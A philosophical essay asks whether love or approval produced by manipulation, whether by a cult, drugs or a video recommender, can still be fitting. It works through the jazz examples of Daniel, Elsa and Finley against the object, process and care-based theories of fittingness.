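# Whether a manipulated origin defeats the fittingness of approval

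## What it means for approval to be fitting

An attitude is fitting when its object merits it. Admiration fits an admirable person, and fear fits a dangerous dog. But people do not always form their attitudes by considering the object. Parents, schools, advertisers, cults, drugs and now AI systems can all make someone like a thing, and philosophers disagree about whether liking produced this way can still be fitting. A related disagreement is about evidence. Widespread approval of something seems to show that it is good, but it is unclear how strong this evidence remains once we learn that somebody made people approve.

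Nora Ammann's 2023 series of posts on aligning AI with human values, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, gives three useful examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds jazz dull and sleeps through part of a concert he attends with a friend who loves it. Suspecting that he is missing something, he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. He struggles to concentrate at first, but gradually he hears the music differently and comes to love it as his friend does. Elsa also has no taste for jazz when she joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz. The cult uses psychological techniques and psychoactive substances on her until she loves it too. Finley has no view of jazz until a video site's recommender system, the software that picks what each user sees, shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed, going to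 concerts and reading books on the subject.

Finley's case is the least clear of the three, partly because a recommender may have an incentive to change its users' preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises earlier research on how such systems can gain an incentive to shift those preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Ammann's workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues more generally that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change.

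Ammann asked which of these changes are legitimate, and looked for the answer in how far each person steered the change and could have stopped it. Whether their love of jazz is fitting is a separate question, about whether jazz merits it. Suppose Daniel, Elsa and Finley all come to love the same records in the same way and just as much. If jazz merits Daniel's love, does it also merit Elsa's?

### Merit and value

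The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* explains fittingness as the relation between a response and an object that merits it, or is worthy of it. McHugh and Way, in *Fittingness First*, describe it as getting things right, and compare it with belief. A belief is correct if it is true. The standard for admiration is a set of features, such as humility and concern for others, and it is fitting to admire a person who has enough of them.

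Approval is fitting only if its object is worth approving of, and following rules is not enough to make it fitting. McHugh, in *Attitudes and the Normativity of Fittingness*, points out that a pianist can play a Mozart sonata correctly, with the right notes in the right order, whether or not the sonata deserves playing. Similarly, a model member of Elsa's cult might love jazz exactly as the cult's rules require, but that love would be fitting only if jazz were worth loving.

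Many philosophers go further and hold a fitting-attitude theory of value, on which to be valuable is to be something it is fitting to value. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 2004) traces the idea to Franz Brentano, who in 1889 called good whatever "can be loved with a love that is correct". In 1947, A. C. Ewing defined "good" as "fitting object of a pro attitude", and counted choice, desire, liking, pursuit, approval and admiration among the pro attitudes. T. M. Scanlon revived the approach in 1998 with a version based on reasons, on which to be valuable is to have other properties that give people reasons to respond favourably. "Approval" can be used broadly for all of Ewing's pro attitudes, so that it includes Elsa's love of jazz.

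On the fitting-attitude theory, a thing is good because it merits approval, not because people approve of it. Persuading more people to love jazz would therefore not make jazz any better. Critics object that this explanation is backwards, since jazz is fitting to love *because* it is good. The question about Elsa can be answered without settling that dispute. Both sides can agree that a person is admirable exactly when it is fitting to admire that person, and disagree only about which fact explains the other.

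Wittgenstein complained in conversation that Ewing had taken three vague concepts and moulded them into a ball, like mud. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, who recount the conversation, reply that it is still worth learning that the three concepts have to fit together.

### The demon and the cup of mud

In the best-known objection to the theory, an evil demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud. (In Roger Crisp's original version, it was a saucer of mud and the penalty was severe pain.) The threat seems like an excellent reason to value the mud. If being valuable just meant that there are reasons to value a thing, the mud would therefore be valuable, but it is worthless. Philosophers call such threats, along with bribes, the wrong kind of reason, because they favour having the attitude without showing that the object merits it.

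An attitude can also be fitting when there is good reason not to have it. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson imagine a rich, generous and touchy friend who will give you fewer presents if he suspects you of envy. That gives you a good reason not to envy him, but it doesn't make his possessions any less enviable.

Some defenders of the theory deny that the threat is a reason to value the mud. They say it is only a reason to *want* to value it, much as a cash prize for having a headache would be a reason to want a headache. Others accept that it is a reason to value the mud but try to distinguish it from reasons of the right kind. Derek Parfit's distinction between facts about the object and facts about the attitude looks promising for the mud case, where the trouble seems to be that all the benefit comes from the valuing, but it does not handle a demon who demands admiration for himself. His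 threat is a fact about the object of the admiration, yet it does not make him admirable.

McHugh and Way's solution is to treat fittingness as basic instead of defining value by reasons. The threat may mean that it is sensible to value the mud, or even that you ought to, but it doesn't make the mud worthy of being valued. Some philosophers say they have no prior grasp of fittingness and so learn little from this. But the judgment that the mud isn't worthy of being valued is about as widely shared as any in this literature.

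The demon's threat does affect whether the attitude is a good one to have. Hooker (2024) distinguishes the benefits or harms of a mental state from its fittingness, and the distinction also applies in ordinary cases. Parents may have a moral duty to cherish their children, however unworthy the children are. Elsa's love of jazz may give her years of pleasure, or it may keep her tied to people who mistreat her. Someone could know all of these effects on her life without knowing whether jazz is any good.

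The demon offers you an incentive to have an attitude but leaves you to form it yourself, whereas Elsa's cult causes the attitude and need not offer any reason for it. So even if everyone agrees that incentives are irrelevant to fittingness, showing that causes are irrelevant too takes a further argument.

### Manipulated origins and outward signs

An attitude has a manipulated origin when it comes from an influence that bypasses or exploits the person's capacity to assess the attitude's object. Not every influence does this, and the definition leaves some hard cases open. There is no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main proposals by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing or undermining reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and finds problems with all of them.

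The trickery accounts would be especially unhelpful here. In 1996, Robert Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. On his account, an emotion falls short if it is not appropriate to the situation, so calling Elsa a victim of manipulation would already come close to calling her love unfitting. A definition that describes only the influence allows that a cult could manipulate someone into loving something excellent. It also leaves out the manipulator's intentions, which many accounts require. This matters for Finley, because it is doubtful that a recommender intends anything.

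This definition makes Elsa's and Daniel's cases clear. Daniel's friend's enthusiasm influenced him, but it did so by leading him to listen. Finley's case is less clear. The videos may have worked like a good radio programme, by pointing out things in the music that Finley then heard, or they may have exploited a weakness for compulsive viewing, with the appreciation coming afterwards. The word "bypasses" doesn't settle the matter on its own, because a strict reading leaves out guilt trips and nagging, while a loose one includes dressing up for a job interview.

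Elsa's case is also milder than some that philosophers discuss. In debates about free will, "manipulation" usually means reprogramming all or most of a person's mental states, whereas Elsa, as far as we know from the story, has acquired only one new love.

Her love is also distinct from the signs of it. Expressed approval is whatever others can record, such as a rating, a click or a choice. A cult member who cannot stand jazz may clap along to stay out of trouble, and Daniel could love jazz for years without rating a single record. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates changes in behaviour from changes in preference, and treats changes in preference as a side effect of AI systems trying to change behaviour. Finley's behaviour may well have changed before Finley's preferences did. During the first week Finley might have kept watching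 only because the next video started by itself, and the site's records would look the same as if the love had already begun.

Expressions can sometimes be fitting in their own right. McHugh allows that a performance may merit applause, so the reluctant cult member may be giving a fine band the applause it deserves without loving the band. Most of the philosophical argument, though, is about the attitude.

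### Four questions about Elsa's love of jazz

We can ask four questions about Elsa's love, and much confusion comes from answering one and treating the others as settled.

- Is it fitting? That is, does jazz merit it?
- Is it well based? Does she love jazz because of the features that make it worth loving?
- Is it authentic? Does the love count as her own?
- Is it informative? Is love that comes about as hers did more likely when its object is valuable than when it is not?

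In *The Subtleties of Fit*, Achs and Na'aman use an imaginary woman called Magnolia to distinguish fitting responses from well-based ones. Magnolia loves only what is loveable and admires only what is admirable. Her responses all match the value of their objects, but she may not have them for the reasons that make them fitting, just as someone can have excellent evidence for a belief and hold it on a hunch. Achs and Na'aman add that her responses might also have gone against her evidence, which would be a different fault.

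Whether a value is authentic depends on whose standard is used. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, defines authentic values as those with a causal history free of coercion and manipulation. By that definition, Elsa's love of jazz is inauthentic. Gladness on reflection that she loves jazz would not show otherwise, Hyun argues, because the gladness may also come from indoctrination.

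The hope that approval can be informative about value is as old as the fitting-attitude theory. Brentano held that love which a person experiences as correct can be a basis for knowledge of the good. Being informative requires much less than knowledge, only a difference in likelihood. It also depends on how an attitude comes about, so a single case of approval, taken by itself, doesn't show whether the approval is informative.

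An attitude can be fitting without being well based, even in ordinary cases. McHugh and Way describe someone who admires Jill solely because Jane, who is reliable, said that Jill is admirable. If Jane is right, the admiration is fitting. It is also informative, because Jane is reliable, and nobody has tampered with it. But it is not well based, because it does not rest on anything about Jill that makes her admirable.

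A man who has loved a bad band since he was sixteen knows he would have loved anything that was playing that summer, and he is happy about it. His love is as much his own as any love could be, but it is neither fitting nor well based, and it isn't evidence of how good the band is. Another enthusiast loves every record, whether for its real merits or, when it is bad, for imaginary ones. Her love of a great record is fitting, well based and her own, but it doesn't help anyone choose what to buy, because she loves the bad records too.

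There is some evidence that people without philosophical training also distinguish fittingness from authenticity. *Why Do Evaluative Judgments Affect Emotion Attributions?*, by Prinzing, Earp and Knobe, reports six studies, most of which used short stories about happiness, love, sadness and hatred. The studies varied whether the emotion was fitting and whether it came from deep down or lay only on the surface. In some cases, changing the emotion's depth affected how willing people were to say that the character had it, but didn't affect their judgements of its fittingness. These results don't show what fittingness depends on.

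In the remaining case, approval is fitting but is not well based, informative or the person's own. A teenager comes close to this if she admires a saxophonist's playing because he has the same name as her grandfather, and he happens to be superb. Her admiration seems fitting, although it is not well based and carries no information about his playing. It is still her own, in that nobody put it there. If a cult had instilled it instead, and jazz is as good as its admirers think, her case would be like Elsa's. On the object view, an attitude's fittingness depends directly only on whether its object has the properties the attitude attributes to it. Elsa's love would then be as fitting as Daniel's. Those who think an attitude's history can bear on its fittingness need not agree.

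## The argument that only the object counts

The case for treating Elsa's love like Daniel's starts from the view that an attitude is fitting if and only if its object has the evaluative property that the attitude attributes to it. Fear of a dog attributes dangerousness to the dog, so the fear is fitting if the dog is dangerous and unfitting if the dog is harmless. Na'aman states this object view in *The Rationality of Emotional Change* but rejects it because he thinks fittingness can also depend on how long an emotion has lasted.

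Other things can still matter indirectly. Na'aman describes meeting a bear in a dark alley. The decision to walk down the alley helps explain why fear is now fitting, but only because it led to the bear. On the object view, if two people face the same bear in the same danger, their fear is equally fitting, whatever brought them there.

In a 2000 paper, D'Arms and Jacobson wrote that "the fittingness of an emotion is like the truth of a belief", and that the considerations relevant to fittingness are those that count as evidence for the emotion's evaluation of its object. Suppose a hypnotist makes Elsa believe that Louis Armstrong was born in New Orleans. Her belief is true because he was born there, even if she has no grounds for it. If fittingness works like truth, a love that a cult put into someone's head can be fitting in the same way.

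### Shape and size

D'Arms and Jacobson also distinguished an emotion's shape from its size. An emotion is unfitting in shape if its object lacks the evaluative feature that the emotion attributes to it, and unfitting in size if the emotion is out of proportion to that feature. Na'aman uses the example of spilt milk. Regret over spilling the milk is unfitting in shape if the milk is still in the bottle. If the milk is on the floor, some regret is fitting, but weeping is unfitting in size because the loss is small. Similarly, Elsa's love of jazz is unfitting in shape if jazz isn't worth loving at all, and unfitting in size if jazz merits a mild fondness and she adores it.

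It is not obvious what the size of an emotion consists of. Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, imagines a man called Tony whose fear correctly represents something as mildly dangerous, but who can attend to nothing else and is desperate to get away. Mason argues that Tony's fear is still disproportionate as a whole. By the same reasoning, Elsa could judge accurately how good jazz is and still love it too much, if she thinks about it all day and neglects everything else.

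More than one intensity of feeling may also fit the same object. Achs and Na'aman imagine an American and an Englishman with identical tastes, each eating the best meal of his life. The American is more delighted, but Achs and Na'aman think both men's delight could be fitting. So if the cult made Elsa slightly more enthusiastic than Daniel, her love would not necessarily be too strong.

### From jazz to Elsa

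With these pieces in place, the argument about Elsa is short.

1. Love of jazz is fitting if and only if jazz has the property that the love attributes to it, which we can call being worth loving.
2. Elsa's love and Daniel's love attribute this property to jazz to the same degree.
3. The cult changed Elsa, but it changed nothing about jazz.
4. So Elsa's love is fitting if and only if Daniel's is.

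The conclusion is only that the manipulated love is as fitting as Daniel's. If jazz is as dull as he once thought, both loves are unfitting, even though his came from weeks of careful listening.

Step 2 holds because we supposed that they love the same records in the same way. A real cult might teach Elsa to love jazz as something holy. She would then be treating jazz as holy, and her love would presumably be unfitting for that reason. But someone who came to the same religious love on their own would be making the same mistake.

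A critic could resist step 3 by building biography into the property. If "worth loving" just means "such that this person's love of it is fitting", then step 1 is true by definition and rules nothing out. Na'aman grants that a version of the object view could work like this, so that whether a mistake is regrettable might depend partly on whether you have already regretted it. He finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree, since resenting a wrong doesn't make it go away and brainwashing Elsa doesn't make jazz any worse. But the argument relies on jazz having merit that is there for any listener to respond to.

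It would also be a mistake to resist the conclusion by counting the cult's wrong to Elsa against the love that came out of it. D'Arms and Jacobson call this kind of inference the "moralistic fallacy", which the philosopher Yao describes as going directly from the moral appropriateness of an emotion to its accuracy. For example, a cruel joke can be funny, so amusement is fitting even though it is wrong to be amused. The inference is even weaker in Elsa's case because the cult's cruelty, unlike the joke's, isn't in the thing she responds to, which is the music.

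### If biographies changed the value of jazz

The fitting-attitude theory gives the object view further support. On that theory, anything that makes it unfitting to value jazz takes value away from jazz. If the cult's methods made it unfitting for Elsa to love jazz, jazz would lack value, or at least lack it for Elsa while keeping it for Daniel, even if they were listening to the same record. The cult could even make jazz worthless to everyone by brainwashing the whole world into loving it. Na'aman argues similarly that if a thing's goodness could depend on whether someone had already fittingly valued it, it might stop being good as soon as someone did.

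Some values vary between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the awesome, which calls for awe from anyone, with the shameful, which calls for shame only from the person who did the shameful thing and perhaps from those close to that person. An act can be shameful for one person and not for another because only one of them did it. It is much harder to see what connection Daniel could have to jazz, and Elsa lack, that would make jazz valuable for him and not for her.

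A more serious weakness is that the argument depends on a very tight link between value and fittingness. In one of Achs and Na'aman's cases, Rose reads in the newspaper that Ivy, a stranger, has won an award, and is filled with pride. Ivy's achievement is worthy of pride, but Rose's pride isn't fitting, because Ivy has nothing to do with her. Achs and Na'aman conclude that if an object has a certain type of value, it follows only that a response of the matching type is fitting for someone at some time. If they are right, jazz could remain just as lovable even if Elsa's love of it were unfitting, because Daniel's fitting love would meet that condition.

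According to Achs and Na'aman, Chris Howard, another philosopher of fittingness, thinks that being regrettable and being fitting to regret are like being a bachelor and being an unmarried man. He says that if something could be one without the other, he would no longer understand either idea. Achs and Na'aman reply that it makes little sense to ask which unmarried men are bachelors, whereas we can sensibly ask who should regret a regrettable thing, and when. This seems a good reply, and if so, the argument from biographies cannot show that origins never matter. Pride plausibly requires some connection with the achievement, which is why Rose's pride is out of place. But the critic still has to explain why loving a piece of music would require a history free of manipulation.

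Orsi and Garcia (2021) object to the fitting-attitude theory itself in *The explanatory objection to the fitting attitude analysis of value*. To explain why admiration fits a great painting and anger doesn't, we have to mention something about admiration, for instance that admirers tend to protect what they admire. But we can explain why the painting is valuable just by mentioning things like its originality and beauty. Orsi and Garcia infer that being valuable and being fitting to value are different properties.

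Orsi and Garcia's objection gives Elsa's critic only limited help. It is directed at the claim that value is nothing more than fittingness, but the argument from biographies works just as well if the two properties are distinct and always go together. Their examples also concern what admiration is like in general, not how a particular admirer came by it.

### Elsa's present love

Both arguments have a gap, because a critic can accept that it is fitting for Elsa to love jazz and still deny that her present love of jazz is fitting. The first claim means that jazz merits love from her, as it does from anyone else. The second is about the particular love that the cult gave her. The argument from biographies does not refute this critic's position, because the value of jazz depends on what it is fitting for people to feel, not on how well Elsa is doing at feeling it.

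The same distinction is familiar from discussions of belief. The evidence in a trial may justify a juror in believing that the defendant is guilty, even though she believes it because she dislikes his tattoos. She has justification for the belief but does not hold it in a justified way. Achs and Na'aman compare this with the difference between an attitude being fitting and being well based.

Defenders of the object view can accept all of this and say that Elsa's love is badly based. If the defendant is guilty, the juror's particular belief that he is guilty is true, even though it rests on her dislike of tattoos. If fittingness is like truth in this way, Elsa's love can be both fitting and badly based.

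This dispute is partly about a word. Critics may want "fitting" to mean "fitting and well based" when they apply it to a particular attitude. In that sense Elsa's love is unfitting, but so is the teenager's admiration for the saxophonist with her grandfather's name, even though nobody has manipulated her.

However, the two diagnoses can disagree. Suppose Elsa leaves the cult, the drugs wear off, and over the next few months she listens to jazz as carefully as Daniel did. Her love never lapses, but by the end it rests on what she hears in the music. She has fixed the problem with her love if it was bad basing, but she can never fix it if it was the love's origin, since the love will always have begun in the cult. It would be strange to tell her that her love is still unfitting and that her only remedy is to stop loving jazz and start again.

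Achs and Na'aman list several signs that a fault in an attitude is a fault of fit, and most of them suggest that the fault in Elsa's love lies in how it is based, not in its fit. One sign is that it sounds natural to call the attitude unmerited, but "jazz doesn't merit Elsa's love" sounds like a complaint about jazz. Unfitting attitudes also seem to misrepresent their objects, and Elsa's love, as described, doesn't represent jazz as any better than Daniel's does.

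They also point out that an attitude can weaken directly when someone notices that it is unfitting, without any effort to control it. This gives the critic more support. Elsa's love might well weaken as she reads the cult's files on her. But people can also lose confidence in a belief when they learn that a hypnotist implanted it, even though the belief may be true. So the direct effect doesn't show whether an attitude is unfitting or only lacks good grounds.

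### Accuracy or merit

Much of this reply depends on the comparison with truth, which philosophers of emotion dispute. Christine Tappolet takes the comparison literally, because on her theory emotions are like perceptions and represent the world as being a certain way. We criticise someone's fear of a harmless spider, and she thinks this suggests that the fear wrongly represents the spider as fearsome, much as vision can misrepresent the colour of a flower.

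Naar (2021), in *The fittingness of emotions*, argues that fittingness is instead a normative relation, in which the object's features support the emotion. In ordinary language, he notes, calling someone worthy of admiration implies that something counts in favour of admiring them, whereas only evidence, not the mere truth of a proposition, counts in favour of believing it. He also argues that unfitting attitudes involve an additional mistake. Someone who desires a saucer of mud because they think it valuable is wrong to desire it as well as wrong about its value, since they could have misjudged the mud without wanting it. Finally, he argues that actions can be appropriate too. An offensive remark may merit retaliation as well as anger, yet retaliation doesn't represent anything.

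Naar's argument about evidence is the part of the case that matters most for Elsa. If someone admires an admirable person without good evidence that the person is admirable, Naar thinks it natural to call the admiration appropriate in one sense and inappropriate in another. We make the same sort of distinction about whether an action was justified, but not about whether a belief is true, because a belief can't be objectively true and subjectively false.

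McHugh and Way don't claim that every fitting attitude is fitting because it is accurate, so they are closer to Naar than their comparison with belief might suggest. McHugh argues separately that fittingness must be normative, because facts about who is admirable or blameworthy are plainly normative, and they are facts about when admiration and blame are fitting.

This mostly doesn't change the verdict on Elsa. If fittingness is accuracy, her love is as accurate as Daniel's. If it is normative support, the reasons for loving jazz are in the music, and they were there before the cult found her. Naar's distinction does allow a critic to say coherently that something about her love is inappropriate. She may have heard only the cult's slogans and never listened properly to a record, and so have no access to the reasons for loving jazz. But Daniel would have the same problem if he had come to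 love jazz on a whim.

A critic might suggest that implanted love is a special kind of attitude with its own standard, which it always fails to meet. McHugh's treatment of schadenfreude, pleasure at another person's misfortune, counts against this. McHugh holds that schadenfreude is a kind of pleasure and is fitting only if the misfortune merits pleasure, which it may never do. It isn't enough that the object really is someone's misfortune. Naming a kind of pleasure doesn't give it its own standard, and the same seems true of naming a kind of love.

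Mason combines the two readings: an emotion is fitting if it represents its object accurately and if reasons of the right kind support the motivation that comes with it. Those reasons have to bear on the object's merit, which again excludes Elsa's history. Mason adds that people often misread D'Arms and Jacobson as reducing fittingness to accuracy. Their later work explains danger as what merits fear, so they can't also explain meriting fear in terms of representing danger accurately.

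The verdict could change on a more radical view. In *Affective Engagement*, Wallin denies that emotions represent anything. He takes them to be ways of engaging with the world that express a person's cares and commitments, and he holds that their fittingness depends on the person's whole evaluative orientation. Elsa's love of jazz might then be unfitting, however good jazz is, because it clashes with everything else she cares about. But if the cult had also changed her other cares to match, the clash would disappear. So even on this view, it is hard to see how a manipulated origin could by itself count against the fittingness of her love.

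### Where manipulation makes a difference

Defenders of the object view can agree that manipulation sometimes makes an attitude unfitting, most simply by making it too strong. If jazz merits warm affection and the cult's drugs leave Elsa ready to sell her house for a rare recording, her love is too strong to be fitting, and would be even if she had loved jazz that much since childhood. If Mason is right that attention and motivation count towards an emotion's strength, a recommender could also make Finley's love of jazz excessive without changing Finley's opinion of how good it is.

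Manipulation can also change the object. Suppose the site's recommender fills a struggling jazz club with people it has turned into fans of the house band. At first the band doesn't deserve their love, but after a year of playing to full rooms it has become very good, and their love is now fitting. Similarly, fear of the bear stops being fitting once the bear walks away.

Sometimes the property that an attitude attributes depends on a person's evidence. The Stanford entry's example is the credibility of a proposition. If the cult shows Elsa forged interviews, it may become credible to her that its leader once played with Duke Ellington, though it isn't credible to Daniel, who knows about the forgery. Believing the story is then fitting for Elsa and unfitting for him, at least in the sense of "fitting" that goes with credibility. Approving of a plan as promising may work the same way, if what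 is promising depends on what one knows. In such cases manipulation makes an attitude fitting that would otherwise be unfitting.

Finally, an attitude can be partly about the origin of another attitude. Na'aman mentions being ashamed of having envied a friend's success. Whether the shame is fitting depends on the earlier envy, because the envy is its object. Daniel might be proud of having taught himself to hear what his friend heard. Elsa, who doesn't know what the cult did to her, might be proud of the same thing. She would be taking credit for an achievement that isn't hers, so her pride is unfitting, even if her love of the music is fitting.

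## Theories on which more than the object counts

Someone who has chuckled all week over the same moderately funny joke seems to have overdone it. Yet on the object view, a joke that stays equally funny merits as much amusement on Friday as it did on Monday. Na'aman concludes that an emotion can be unfitting in length as well as in shape and size. How long the amusement has lasted is a fact about the person rather than the joke.

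If facts about a person's past can affect fittingness, it may matter that a cult produced Elsa's love of jazz. Such facts can matter on Na'aman's process view, which ties fittingness to the course of a person's attitudes over time. On other theories, fittingness depends on what the person cares about or on the responses of a suitably placed judge.

### Emotions that run their course

If a husband's death is the reason for his widow's grief, and that reason never goes away, it seems that she should grieve just as intensely for the rest of her life. Some philosophers accept something close to this. Others look for a change in the emotion's object. Pamela Hieronymi, for example, treats resentment as a protest against the threat that a past wrong still poses, and an apology can remove that threat.

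Na'aman thinks both groups assume that an emotion stays fitting as long as the facts that made it fitting persist. He rejects this assumption and argues that some emotions are "rationally self-consuming", meaning they become less fitting the longer they last. In *Emotions and Process Rationality*, he compares them to applause. Clapping dies down after a fine performance because a fitting response takes a certain amount of time, not because the audience has changed its mind about the music or been interrupted.

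Na'aman argues that grief becomes less fitting the longer a person has been grieving, regardless of how long ago the death happened. In one case, a letter brings news of a friend's death long after it happened. The reader's grief may fittingly fade later than the grief of people who heard at once, even though the same amount of time has passed since the death.

Na'aman calls the length of a mourner's grief a background condition, a fact that helps to explain why something else is or isn't a reason. Having grieved for a year is not itself a reason to stop, and the mourner's reason for whatever grief remains is still the death. Love can also be a background condition. If you love Helen, her death gives you a reason to grieve, which it would not do without the love, but your grief is about her death and not about your love. The connection that pride requires works the same way. A stranger who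 marries a great artist can then fittingly be proud of the artist's work, even though the work hasn't changed.

Elsa's critic can state the complaint better by appealing to a background condition. Perhaps the merits of jazz give someone a reason to love it only if nobody implanted the love. The critic can then object without claiming that the cult made jazz any worse. The argument from biographies doesn't refute this view, because the condition isn't part of what makes jazz valuable.

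However, Na'aman doesn't propose this condition, and it doesn't follow from what he does propose. He mostly adds facts about a person's own attitudes at other times, such as whether she has already grieved. The cult's drugs are not among Elsa's attitudes, so the critic would still have to argue that they matter.

### Implanted relief and implanted admiration

On the process view, some implanted attitudes are unfitting. Na'aman says that, crudely put, relief is not fitting without earlier frustration or anxiety, and satisfaction is not fitting without earlier desire. Suppose the cult gives Elsa a drug that makes her feel relieved that her sister's operation went well. The operation did go well, but Elsa had never worried about it, so on the process view her relief is unfitting.

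Elsa's relief is unfitting because it lacks the necessary history, not because a drug produced it. It would have lacked that history even if she had simply woken up relieved, without anyone's interference. And if the cult had spent a week frightening her with invented stories about the surgeon, her relief at the good news would have had the necessary history, even though that history began with manipulation.

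It is also doubtful that relief always needs earlier anxiety. A passenger who slept through her flight might learn at the gate that an engine had failed over the sea. Her relief seems fitting, though she was never anxious. And the object view can explain Elsa's case by saying that relief presents its object as the end of something that weighed on you or threatened you. Na'aman considers a version of the object view that includes a person's past attitudes in what the emotion is about, and thinks it would not differ significantly from his own.

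Na'aman's discussion of grief and medication is more useful to Elsa's critic. He imagines a drug that lets mourners skip the pain of grief without any psychological repercussions. Ordinary mourners also find some peace eventually, but through grieving. Na'aman finds it plausible that the same peace would be neither fitting nor rational if it had not come from grieving. Elsewhere he compares such end-states to having a PhD or winning a basketball game, which requires playing it, whereas a trophy can be obtained in various ways.

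Here the cause of the attitude does matter. The mourner's peace is fitting only if it comes out of her grieving, so peace produced directly by a drug is unfitting even if she has also grieved. When an attitude is fitting only as the outcome of a particular process, a manipulated origin will usually make it unfitting, because manipulators tend to replace the process with something quicker.

The fittingness of admiration doesn't seem to depend on a process. Someone who hears Ella Fitzgerald for the first time on a car radio may admire her singing before the song is over, and his admiration doesn't seem less fitting for having come so quickly. Na'aman claims only that *some* attitudes depend on a process for their fittingness, and he doesn't argue that admiration is one of them. If admiration needs no particular history to be fitting, then implanted admiration can't be unfitting because it lacks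 one.

There may be one exception, since Na’aman argues that an emotion can come too soon. Amusement that arrived at the same instant as the joke could not be a response to it, and he says he can only imagine such amusement as creepy and fake. If a drug makes Elsa admire a record before she has heard a note, her admiration is not yet a response to the music either. But this criticism no longer applies once she has played the record and what she hears informs her admiration. Even before then, her admiration could be fitting without being well based, like admiration for Jill that rests only on Jane's word.

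### Love that takes time

Elsa loves jazz, and love may need more of a history than admiration does. Na'aman suggests that love is self-augmenting, so that more of it becomes fitting the longer it lasts. Even if two people get on very well, it would be unfitting for one to love the other after a week as deeply as people love those they have known for many years. Gaining more information about the other person wouldn't make that deeper love fitting, just as it doesn't for a stalker or a private detective who knows a great deal about someone.

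He suggests more tentatively that the same is true of enjoying art. Years of going to concerts might make greater enjoyment fitting even if they did little to improve the concertgoer's taste. This is hard to check, because people who have listened for years nearly always hear more than they used to, and that alone could explain why their greater enjoyment is fitting.

But suppose he is right, and the cult gave Elsa in one weekend the love of jazz that her neighbour has after forty years of collecting records. Her love would be too deep for her history. It would be equally so if a blow to the head had caused it, and if she kept listening, it could stop being too deep. In the original story, Elsa loves jazz only as much as Daniel does after several weeks of attentive listening. On this view, her love lacks at most a few weeks of listening.

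Amélie Rorty had made a stronger claim about love in the 1980s, in an essay on what she called the historicity of psychological attitudes. She argued that to identify one person's love for another, we have to look at how the two have affected each other over time, as well as at the lover's feelings and the beloved's good qualities. Loving someone in this way changes the lover, and the love changes as the beloved changes. In her subtitle, Rorty reverses a line from a Shakespeare sonnet to claim that love is not love if it fails to alter when it finds alteration.

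A love potion that made someone permanently devoted to another person, however that person changed, would not produce love in Rorty's sense. A potion that only started the attachment might lead to love if the couple then spent years paying attention to each other. The first potion fails because it makes the lover unresponsive, which can also happen without a potion. Rorty's account is hard to apply to records, which don't change in response to the people who love them, but it would better suit a band that has played to the same regulars for twenty years.

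### Whether emotions merely reset

Moller (2025), in *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time*, doubts that a person's emotional history affects fittingness, even in the case of grief. He thinks emotions fade instead because they have to reset to keep serving functions such as alerting us to changes. Someone whose anger at her parents stuck at its maximum when she was ten couldn't register anything they did to her afterwards. So our emotions fade whether or not they are still fitting, and Moller thinks that when they fade we often fail to respond to something that still merits a strong response.

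Moller compares this to how we feel about large numbers of deaths. Our capacity to feel is limited, so we don't feel a thousand times worse about ten thousand deaths than about ten, but we shouldn't conclude that the later deaths matter less. He suspects that the process view rests on a similar mistake, treating a limit on what we can feel as a standard for what we should feel.

His main example against the process view is a new parent who is overjoyed for a few weeks after the birth and then returns to normal. Some months later a journal rejects the parent's article, and everything seems hopeless until the parent sees the baby, thinks about what it means to have a child, and is intensely happy again. If the first weeks of happiness had used up the reasons for being happy, this new happiness would be unfitting, which is hard to believe.

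This is a good objection to the idea that emotions permanently use up their fittingness. Na'aman could say that the right process includes such returns. But he would then need to explain which processes are fitting, and Moller doubts that anyone can. Moller suggests that about three months sounds like a reasonable time for grief to fade, rather than two hours or ten years, mostly because that is what we observe.

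Moller also draws on Chris Howard's view that whatever is regrettable is always fitting to regret, and vice versa. If so, past grief could make further grief unfitting only by making the loss less grievable, and it doesn't do that. Moller admits that this argument comes uncomfortably close to begging the question, since defenders of the process view hold that something can remain regrettable when regret is no longer fitting.

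Na'aman says the reader's grief should fade later because it began later, but a mechanism that resets emotions after they spike would also start when the letter arrived, so the late letter doesn't decide between the two views. They differ more clearly over the mourner who takes the drug. Both can call her immediate peace unfitting, the process view because she skipped the grieving and Moller's because her loss is as great as ever. But if her loss would have been just as great after a year of ordinary grieving, Moller has to say that peace would have been unfitting then too, so on his view the drug itself makes no difference to fittingness.

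He would presumably treat Elsa the same way. One of his passing examples is a person who screams at the sight of rabbits, and he suggests that hypnosis or an accident might explain it. The fear is a mistake because rabbits pose no threat, whether or not a hypnotist was involved.

### Cares that someone implanted

A person's history might also matter indirectly, by shaping what they care about. Wallin holds that fittingness depends partly on a person's cares and commitments, and suggests that values like being admirable are also relational, meaning that they depend on both the person and the object.

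This view weakens the argument from biographies, which relied on the claim that it is odd for the same record to be worth loving for Daniel but not for Elsa. If lovability is relational, this need not be odd. But if fittingness depends on what people care about, can a cult make new attitudes fitting by giving people new things to care about?

Suppose the cult makes Elsa love a particular jazz club, and the club burns down. If only her present cares matter, her grief is fitting, since she loved the club and it is gone. This view seems right in ordinary cases. Hormones may help make new parents love their babies, but nobody would tell a bereaved father that his grief was unfitting because a hormone had bypassed his capacity to assess the child. Similarly, if a man first loved his stepdaughter because someone had drugged his coffee, and then brought her up for twenty years, his grief at her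 death would surely be fitting.

On this kind of view, manipulation can make attitudes fitting that otherwise wouldn't be. Once Elsa loves the club, it is fitting for her to be afraid when it can't pay the rent and grateful to whoever lends it the money. The cult only has to implant the love, and the fear and gratitude will follow as she responds sensibly to events.

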